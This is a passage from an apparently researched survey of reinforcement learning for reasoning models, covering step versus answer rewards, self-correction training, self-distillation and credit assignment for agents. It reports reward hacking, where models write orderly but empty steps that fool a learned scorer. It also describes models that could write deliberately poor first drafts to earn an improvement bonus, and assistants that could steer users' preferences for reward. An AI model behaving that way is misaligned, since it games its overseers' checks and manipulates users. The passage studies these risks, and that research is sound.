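Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, even though they were the smallest dataset. Completion labels did slightly better for choosing answers, but none of the four models beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to right answers reached through faulty working, which were more common on harder problems. A model that correctly rejects such an answer loses a point on the answer-choosing test.

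The Qwen team then kept only the solutions where repeated completion and the model judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the data. Filtering a larger dataset this way produced a 7-billion-parameter model with an F1 of 73.5 that chose correctly 67.6% of the time.

Reward models can also learn to score steps without step labels. Nikulkov, at Meta, trained reward models on ordinary comparisons of whole responses, but added two terms to the loss. One pulls the score at every token toward the final score, and the other pulls neighboring scores together. The score at each point then approximates the expected final reward, and the difference between two points is the credit for the text between them. When a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered afterward. Given only the first halves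 of two responses, a 32-billion-parameter reward model picked the better response 88.9% of the time, up from 60.1% without the new terms. At finding errors, though, an 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 44.9, compared with 78.3 for a model that was trained on step labels but was nine times as large.

### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of feedback on the steps and feedback on the final answer. Their best system lowered the final-answer error on GSM8K from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%. It also lowered the trace error, which is the rate of faulty reasoning among solutions with correct answers, from 14.0% to 3.4%. The two earlier records belonged to different systems.

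Their reinforcement learning fine-tuned the model on a selection of its own solutions, and the versions differed in what did the selecting:

| Training | How the system picks its answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Selecting by the answer alone | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Selecting by the answer alone | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
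| Selecting by an outcome-trained reward model | The same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then selecting by an outcome-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then selecting by a step-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Selecting solutions by their final answer alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating full human solutions, and it required one to four tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But the intermediate steps were worse. One model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes masks twice each time. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

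The best run used a reward model trained on outcomes, not steps. Its advantage over the step-trained version is too small to matter, because disagreement among annotators means its 3.4% reasoning error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8%. The outcome-trained reward model's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. Training on outcome labels can therefore produce a reward model that assesses the steps, whereas checking the answer directly ignores them. They warn that this may be specific to arithmetic, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

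Lightman and colleagues tested harder problems and found a clearer advantage for step labels. However, they kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, rather than training it with reinforcement learning, and compared how well reward models chose among its answers. The step-trained reward model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. It solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, choosing among 100 samples, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

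The two large reward models had trained on different data, so the team repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model to supply the step labels. Small models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. Part of the advantage came from solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which an answer check labels as correct. But step labels still gave better results when the large model also supplied the outcome labels, which removed much of this mislabeling.

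Using a reward model to choose among a fixed generator's outputs is easier than using it to train the generator, because a fixed generator can't learn to produce more of the text that the reward model misjudges. That step scores worked well for choosing outputs in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that they make good training rewards.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and labels from people are too expensive at scale. Third, the reward models are prone to reward hacking and take extra resources to retrain. This third reason is also why the researchers used no learned reward models for R1-Zero's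 reasoning tasks.

They still found process reward models good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, in line with the results of Lightman and colleagues. The researchers also tried using a value model to guide a tree search over partial solutions, hoping that the policy and the value model would improve each other over many rounds. This failed too, because the number of possible continuations was enormous and an accurate value model was hard to train.

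*DeepSeek-R1* adds that these failures don't show that such methods can't work. It gives no measurements of the failures, so they are best read as one team's experience with the step scorers available in 2024.

### Steps, answers or a mixture

The objection about reward hacking applies to learned scorers. A step reward can also come from a rule, as Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, showed with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K with GRPO, sampling five responses per problem. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for running more than 50% over the reference length. The hybrid versions used

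R = λ · (process reward) + (1 − λ) · (outcome reward)

| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.75% |

Rewarding the steps beat rewarding the answer by 10 percentage points. One likely reason is that partial credit still separates better attempts from worse ones when a small model gets every sample wrong. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the score at λ = 0.1 is low because the step and answer rewards conflict, but they report only one result per setting, so the low score could also be due to chance.

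The process reward here depends partly on the final answer, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces it. It also gives no credit for valid steps that aren't in the reference solution. A high weight on steps can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. At λ = 0.9, a wrong answer with three of four steps matching earns 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, while a right answer with two of four matching earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

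Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that step rewards also made the reasoning more valid, but their measurements show the opposite. The reasoning was logically sound in 22% of cases after training on steps only, 40% after training on answers only, and 60% at λ = 0.9. The model trained on steps also wrote the longest chains, deviating from the reference by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for answers only. Many of its individual calculations were right, but the chains contradicted themselves. These figures come from just 45 questions. Oddly, the model trained on steps matched the reference steps less often than the one trained on answers, even though its training rewarded matching them.

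### Steps that only look right

The main objection to step rewards is that a model may learn to write steps that look right to the scorer but don't lead to a correct answer. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) give a clear example in *VeriGate*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the product of its step scores as the whole reward. The scores came from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The trained model's accuracy on GSM8K ended at 31.16%, compared with 71.11% for a model rewarded only for its answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the figures were 14.20% and 39.80%.

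On a set of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly during training while the share of correct answers stayed flat. A second scorer, trained on Math-Shepherd data, graded the same responses and gave them an average of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the scorer used in training. In a geometry problem about nested circles and squares, the model's response opened with a numbered step that only restated the question. It continued in the same orderly format and earned a high score, but its answer was wrong.

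The damage was much smaller in a larger model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on step scores alone scored 92.00% on GSM8K, compared with 92.33% when trained on answers only, and it also did slightly worse on most other tests. The collapse is evidently not inevitable, but this experiment doesn't show why the larger model was less affected.

One reply to the objection is to use the scores better. Agrawal and colleagues propose VeriGate, which uses the step scorer only when every sampled response to a problem is wrong. If some are right and some wrong, training is ordinary GRPO. It is common for every response to be wrong. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct response to 45.6% of the MATH problems and 82.9% of those in a harder set.

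In an all-wrong group, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the response. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so a step gets more credit if good steps follow it. It then subtracts the average over all steps in the group from each sum and divides by the standard deviation. A trick that raises every sum in the group equally therefore gains nothing, but a trick that only some of the responses use still puts them ahead. If the scores are all positive, a response with more steps also builds up larger sums, so padding could still be rewarded.

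With VeriGate, the smaller model scored 72.10% on GSM8K and 41.60% on MATH-500. Without the restriction to groups where every answer was wrong, it scored 67.7% and 34.00%. Adding the same restriction to the failed method, which multiplied the step scores together, raised its results to 71.00% and 39.60%. When the scorer is used therefore seems to matter more than how its scores are combined.

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains over answer-only training of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, but these are relative gains that depend heavily on small tests. The larger model's rise from 6.67% to 10.00% on AIME is one extra problem out of 30. That model gained nothing on GSM8K and less than one point on MATH-500. The smaller model scored 44.40% on MATH-500 with Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, and lower with VeriGate.

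In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) use step scores on every problem. Their method, PROGRS, adds a weighted step score to each response's ordinary advantage. For wrong responses, it first subtracts the mean step score of all the wrong responses in the group, so that on average they get no bonus from their step scores.

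In their example, the model has to maximize (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumes all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument is fluent and well organized, and its step score is 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the wrong responses in the group, 0.643, leaves a bonus of only 0.093. The response still ranks above messier wrong ones, but the wrong responses as a whole get no net bonus.

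Subtracting the average bonus changes the expected gradient, although Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce noise that leaves that gradient unchanged. The average of ∇log π over wrong responses alone is nonzero and points in the direction that makes wrong answers more likely, so a positive average bonus pushes the model toward wrong answers. The subtraction removes this effect, which would explain why it improved accuracy as much as it did.

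A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained on the hardest MATH problems. With PROGRS and eight samples per problem, it scored 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for answer-only training with 16 samples. Without the subtraction, the score was 67.8%, worse than not using step scores. A smaller part of the gain came from lowering the scores of responses whose step scores jumped up and down.

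With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were mixed. PROGRS did better on MATH-500, 81.5% to 77.3%, but worse on the AMC competition problems, 57.0% to 66.0%. Comparing the number of samples also makes the method look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter scorer on every response.

### Harder checks and better checkers

Another reply is to replace the learned step scorer with a check that is harder to fool. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned scorer brings back the weakness that verifiable rewards had removed. It proposes building reasoning from operations with declared input and output types, so that a program can check every step against its declaration. This check needs no step labels, and a model can't pass it through persuasive wording. But it works only for steps that fit this format,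 and a step can pass the type check and still be the wrong one to take.

Learned checkers have also improved. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address the problem that labels such as those in PRM800K stop at the first error, although reasoning models often recover. For each step, their model estimates the probability α that the step breaks a sound derivation and the probability β that it repairs a broken one. If p is the probability that the derivation is sound, then

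pₜ = pₜ₋₁ · (1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) · βₜ

In the coat problem, suppose p is 1 after the first step and the second step has α = 0.9. Then p falls to 0.1. If the correction has α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, p rises again to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.82. Since the final p depends on every step, a label for the final answer also trains the estimates for the steps before it. Gan and colleagues used only 20% of PRM800K, with three answer-labeled solutions for every step-labeled one. Reinforcement learning with rewards from their model gave results 2.1% better on average than with the Qwen team's scorer.

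*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check solutions without using step labels. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the whole. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model marked the steps. GRPO also assigns credit to the tokens of those marks, and a model that checks the steps properly is more likely to reach the correct verdict.

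With 3,200 labeled solutions, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter scorer reached 78.3, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, reached 87.9. Older methods that learned step scores from outcome labels reached at most 28.6 with the same amount of data. Those methods scored steps without reasoning first.

Fan and colleagues support the result with an inequality from information theory. The information about the steps that the model's reasoning must contain is at least

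(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the steps are known)

If these are 1, 0.29 (which corresponds to a wrong-verdict rate of 5%) and 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.51 bits about the steps. The inequality shows when the method should fail, for example if the model can guess the outcome without reading the steps. It can't explain how well the method works, so the case for the method rests on the test scores. A right-or-wrong outcome carries at most one bit, while finding one wrong step among ten equally likely ones takes 3.3 bits.

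A checker with a high F1 can still fail as a reward. Agrawal and colleagues' small model learned to exploit a scorer with an F1 of 73.5, among the best for scorers of its size when it came out.

### When nobody can check the answer

Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome feedback where there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback elsewhere. But judging steps often requires more expertise than judging results. In chip design, for instance, a program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, while only a specialist can say whether a particular design decision was sound.

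Checkers trained on outcomes are also less helpful outside mathematics. Fan and colleagues tested theirs on AI agents that search the web and use tools. In these tasks, a clumsy action may do no harm and a sensible one may fail. The share of runs in which their checker correctly identified the first bad action rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

Uesato and colleagues also give a safety argument for process feedback. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could get more reward by gradually steering users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't reinforce the manipulation.

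This argument works only if the step reward measures whether the action itself was acceptable. Rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success does not protect against manipulation, because a manipulative action that makes a high rating more likely counts as progress.

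## Can reward teach a model to improve its own drafts?

Individual steps are hard to grade, but a draft is a complete answer, so a verifier that can check the final answer can check every draft. Developers can therefore train a model to write a draft and revise it after rereading it or receiving feedback. This works best when the feedback contains something the model could not have known while writing the first draft, such as which tests its code failed. Without new information, models tend to learn to write a better first draft and leave it unchanged.

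### What to reward

Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of two drafts, each 1 if the draft is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers can reward only the last draft, every draft, or the improvement, r₂ − r₁. They can also reward both drafts and add a bonus of α times the improvement. With α = 2, the totals are:

| First draft | Second draft | Last draft only | Both drafts | Improvement only | Both drafts plus bonus |
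|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The bonus encourages revision, but a model can also earn it by writing a deliberately poor first draft. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, and rereading doesn't help. If it gives its best answer twice, it earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. If it first gives an answer it can tell is wrong and then its best one, it earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, although the user gets the same final answer.

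The total in the last column is (1 − α) · r₁ + (1 + α) · r₂. At α = 1 the first draft has no effect on the total, and at any higher value a correct first draft lowers it. One safeguard is to credit the bonus only to the second draft's tokens, so that it can't reinforce a bad first draft.

### Why models stop revising

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) studied revision without outside feedback. After Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a MATH problem, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. Before reinforcement learning, revising lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% on the first draft to 41.4% on the second, because it made right answers wrong more than three times as often as it corrected wrong ones.

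Supervised fine-tuning barely helped. Training on wrong answers paired with right ones made second drafts 1.8 percentage points better than first drafts. Adding pairs in which both drafts were right eliminated the gain, and no second draft changed whether the answer was right. The model also got better at correcting the starting model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own mistakes, which had changed during training.

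Reinforcement learning uses fresh drafts, which solves the second problem but not the first. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second draft, both drafts improved, but the gap between them did not widen. They explain that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to revise or by learning to give its best answer first and change nothing. The model probably learns the second strategy sooner because most of the revisions that affected correctness before training made a right answer wrong, so leaving the answer alone was an immediate improvement. Once the model rarely changes an answer, the samples contain few successful revisions for the reward to reinforce.

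Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second draft and uses a strong KL penalty to keep first drafts close to the starting model's. Since first drafts can hardly improve, the model has to revise better to get more reward. The second stage rewards both drafts and adds the improvement bonus, with a recommended α above 1.

| Task and model | First draft right | Second draft right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
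|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval (code), untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval (code), SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, revising lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, though the trained model also had fewer wrong first answers to fix. On HumanEval, where the model wrote short programs, most of the improvement came from fixing more errors.

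Both parts of the method contributed to the gain from revising on MATH, which was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. First-draft accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus, so there was no sign that the bonus had taught the model to write poor first drafts. The researchers trained only one round of revision. Today's reasoning models do much of their checking inside a single response, which the next section covers.

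### Test results between drafts

A program can run a model's code and return any errors, which gives the model new information. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) at Meta trained Llama models on competitive programming problems, with up to three attempts at each. After each attempt, a program ran public tests and added any failures or error messages to the conversation. The conversation ended when the public tests passed or the attempts ran out. The final solution received a reward of +1 if it passed all the public tests and a hidden set of private ones, and −1 otherwise. An attempt without valid code received a penalty of 0.2. Keeping some tests private stopped the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback.

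The model learned to revise even though the reward essentially depends only on the last draft. Failed tests probably explain this, because repeating the same program would fail again. Revision also stops once the public tests pass, so the model seldom has a chance to break a correct program.

Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's solve rate on the CodeContests test set from 27.5% to 40.1% when it had three attempts with feedback between them. Before training, feedback barely helped. The model solved 26.2% with three separate attempts and no feedback, and the untrained models often repeated the same program even when the feedback showed the error. After training, separate attempts solved 30.3%, so most of the improvement depended on feedback. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer errors.

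Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 10.5% to 16.0% when it received test results as feedback, but lowered it from 11.8% to 9.7% when it made three separate attempts. The model had learned to use test results but had not become better at writing programs without them.

### From a critique to a better first draft

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used written critiques during training but tested the model without them, because users usually want a good answer on the first try and critiques may not be available. Their first method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from the output it produces when given a more informative prompt. The model writes a draft, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the revision more likely as a response to the original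 prompt alone.

Suppose a quarter of the first drafts are right, and every revision is right. If the baseline is the average reward of the revisions, each revision has an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from a critique that always works. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first drafts, which gives each revision an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Their second method trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn reward. The model learns more from a wrong answer this way than from a reward of zero alone, since the critique may identify the broken rule or faulty calculation. The model can also use this skill to criticize its own drafts later, although the benefit leveled off after a few rounds.

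The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the critic. These are the scores for first drafts:

| Task | GRPO, one draft | GRPO, two drafts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
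| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Adding only a critique and a second draft to GRPO usually did not improve the first draft, though Binary Matrix was a striking exception. The new methods helped most on puzzles and stories, where training and test tasks were similar, and much less on MATH-500, for which the model had trained on a different problem set. Self-distillation was less effective when the critique was replaced with a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was a far larger model, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge transferred to the smaller one.

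### A teacher that has seen the feedback

A model can also learn from feedback without writing a revision. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced, one model has two roles. The student writes an answer. The teacher is the same model, or a slowly updated copy of it, with the feedback added to its prompt. It goes through the student's answer and calculates how probable each token is now that the feedback is available. The advantage of a token is

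A = log [π(token | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | prompt, earlier tokens)]

In one example of SDPO, the prompt asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The student writes a Python range that ends at n + 1, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the student gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1, its advantage is log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect keep about the same probability and get an advantage near zero. GRPO would have penalized every token in the function equally. SDPO can also learn from a group in which every answer fails, as long as there are error messages.

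If the environment returns only a pass or a fail, the teacher's prompt can include one of the student's own successful answers to the same question. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% with this kind of feedback, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its responses were less than a third as long. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged into one number per response, so the feedback helped even without separate credit for each token. SDPO's lead grew with model size, and on the smallest model in one of the two families tested, it did worse than GRPO.

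### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

The LiveCodeBench comparison was flawed because it evaluated SDPO on the same problems used for training. Training used half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then split the problems, rather than each problem's tests, into training and test sets. On new problems, GRPO improved three models by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered their scores by 0.5 to 9.9 points. Even on the training problems, GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen models after about 160 steps, twice the length of the original comparison.

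The science results had a similar weakness. After 200 steps, models trained with SDPO and GRPO were about equally accurate on the subjects they had trained on. But training on any one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

SDPO may still be useful for solving one particular problem when it doesn't matter what else the model forgets. Hübotter and colleagues used it to train a model on single hard questions and found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

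A related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), puts a worked solution in the teacher's prompt instead of feedback. It usually also turns thinking mode, in which Qwen3 models write a long chain of thought, on for the teacher and off for the student. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the worked solution and the teacher's thinking mode separately. The table gives the student's average score with thinking off on three mathematics competitions. Before training, it was 19.3%.

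| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher with thinking on | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The improvement came from the teacher's thinking mode, and the correct solution added nothing. Students of a thinking teacher learned to think at length even with their own thinking mode off. Their responses were 2.7 to 5.8 times as long and often included the marker that closes a thinking block. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) also found no benefit from giving the teacher the solution. Students whose teachers lacked it scored higher than students whose teachers had it, by 15.2 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

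The teachers did use the solution when they had to solve the problem themselves. When Qiu and Agarwal had the 8-billion-parameter teacher continue from a student's mistake, it reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time with the worked solution and 63.0% without it. But when they asked teachers that had the solution whether a partial answer was correct so far, the teachers caught only 13% to 25.5% of the wrong ones. A model can finish a problem by following the solution without noticing where the student went wrong. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites research showing that finding an error can require reasoning, which a teacher that only assigns probabilities has no opportunity to do. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qiu and Agarwal's teachers could reason before judging and still missed most errors.

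Another difficulty is that the student can't see the reference solution in the teacher's prompt. Suppose that, at points that look alike to the student, half of the reference solutions continue with algebra and half with a diagram. The teacher knows which to choose each time, but the student can only learn to give each option a probability of one half. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that such a student can at best match the average of the teacher's probabilities, which can leave it less certain than before. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes students that imitated the teacher so literally that they referred to "the given solution" when they had received only the question.

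Adhinarta and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the direction of each method's updates with the policy gradient on new problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and negative for opposing ones. If the teacher matched the optimal policy π* from the section on algorithms, imitating it would move the model in the same direction as the policy gradient. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17. SDPO's updates were much less noisy than GRPO's, but that helps little if they point away from the policy gradient.

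These objections apply less to Song and colleagues' method, which checks each revision and uses its reward to decide how strongly to reinforce it. In SDPO, the teacher's probabilities alone determine the update. However, the studies that raised these objections tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, so a larger model might be a better teacher.

### One reward for dozens of actions

An agent that searches the web or repairs software may take dozens of actions before anyone can judge the result. *TRACE* (2026) points out that GRPO gives useful tool calls the same credit as redundant or harmful ones in the same run.

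A turn is the natural unit for assigning credit more finely. In each turn, the agent writes a response, which may contain a tool call, and the environment replies. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) distinguishes between rewarding only the final result, giving the sum of all turn rewards at the end, and giving each turn its own reward. The sum contains more information than the final result alone, but the algorithm still can't recover each turn's reward from it.

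MT-GRPO, a method described in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), gives early turns credit for their own quality plus a share of the credit for the outcome. Suppose an agent makes a useful search, repeats it to no purpose, and then answers correctly. The outcome has an advantage of +1, and early turns receive half of it. If the two searches have advantages of +0.6 and −0.9 for quality, their totals are:

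- Useful search: 0.6 + 0.5 = +1.1
- Repeated search: −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4
- Correct answer: +1, from the outcome alone

With only a final reward, the repeated search would also have received +1. But the method needs a reliable measure of search quality. An agent could learn to exploit a poor one, just as models exploited step scores in mathematics.

The turn rewards can come from several sources. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes TARL, which has a language model judge every turn. TARL outperformed strong reinforcement learning baselines on τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools. Another method in the survey uses rules to score the turns a program can check and a model to judge the rest, and did significantly better than either alone. A third, ITPO, derives turn rewards from final outcomes without training a separate reward model. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it was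 competitive with value models trained to judge turns and needed much less computation. Comparisons like these need repeating on tasks the agents haven't trained on, given SDPO's results on new problems.

Assigning credit by turn can also be too coarse, since one response may contain both a good plan and a badly written command. RLEF trained a value model to estimate the value of whole turns and gave every token in a response the same advantage, which worked best in early experiments. *VETTA* (2026) estimates values for both turns and tokens. It centers the token advantages within each response, so they shift credit between tokens while the turn's advantage sets the overall level. It achieved strong results on four agent benchmarks.

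Researchers are also applying self-distillation to agents. *PCSD* (2026) keeps the ordinary reward and adds a teacher's token-level guidance. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) addresses tasks that have no reward. Its analysis suggests that putting the environment's replies in the teacher's prompt isn't enough, so it also trains the agent to predict those replies, much as Song and colleagues trained a model to predict critiques. Predicting the replies made the teacher's guidance more useful, and learning from the teacher improved the predictions.

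## What changes in the reasoning when only the answer is rewarded?

Reasoning models often draft an answer, check it and correct it within a single response, and the reward depends only on the final answer. Under this training, their reasoning gets longer, includes more checking and becomes less varied. They also solve more problems on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches new ways of reasoning or makes models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally.

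### What happened to R1-Zero

R1-Zero is a useful case because it was given no examples of careful reasoning before reinforcement learning. Over 10,400 training steps, its responses grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens. Accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easy levels reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there.

The DeepSeek team also counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". By the end of training there were five to seven times as many as at the start. Responses also grew several times longer, so unless the count is adjusted for length, it doesn't show that the model checked itself more often per line of reasoning. The timing of "wait" is more informative. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the word was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between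 steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Some of the late increase in "wait" may therefore reflect the higher limit.

In the best-known example, the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation.

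R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. Its starting model had learned both languages, and the reward didn't depend on which one the reasoning used. When the team later trained a 7-billion-parameter model without a reward for keeping to one language, the mixing grew worse during training. Adding that reward kept the language consistent, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores, so there is little sign that the mixing was useful.

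### What the starting model could already do

Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which R1-Zero was made. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in some of its responses, as did nearly all the other pretrained models they tested. Reward made this behavior more frequent but didn't create it.

The habit of reconsidering isn't reliably useful either. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its work, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reconsideration. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reconsideration were no more accurate. But a model may reconsider mostly when an attempt is already going badly, so this comparison can't show that reconsidering is useless.

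The growth in length has at least two causes. One is that GRPO's original formula penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, as the section on algorithms explained. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, responses also grew longer with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, but the growth leveled off and wrong answers were much shorter. With the original formula, responses kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also links the bias to wrong answers. In a simpler fine-tuning method, training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone.

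The bias can't easily explain all of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses. Its correct responses to the MATH questions averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the starting model, even though the formula favors short responses among correct ones. Encouraging long wrong answers could still have made the model wordier in general, but longer reasoning probably also earned more reward.

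Some apparent gains from training come from the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.5% on five mathematics benchmarks with its usual prompt format and 38.2% when given only the question. After reinforcement learning it reached 51.4%. Dropping the prompt format would therefore have produced nearly half of the 24.9-point improvement without any training.

Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's benchmark score from 3.3% to only 6.8%. After Liu and colleagues pretrained the model further on mathematical text and worked problems, the same procedure raised its score from 0.1% to 20.7%, so its score before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to how much it could learn.

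### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

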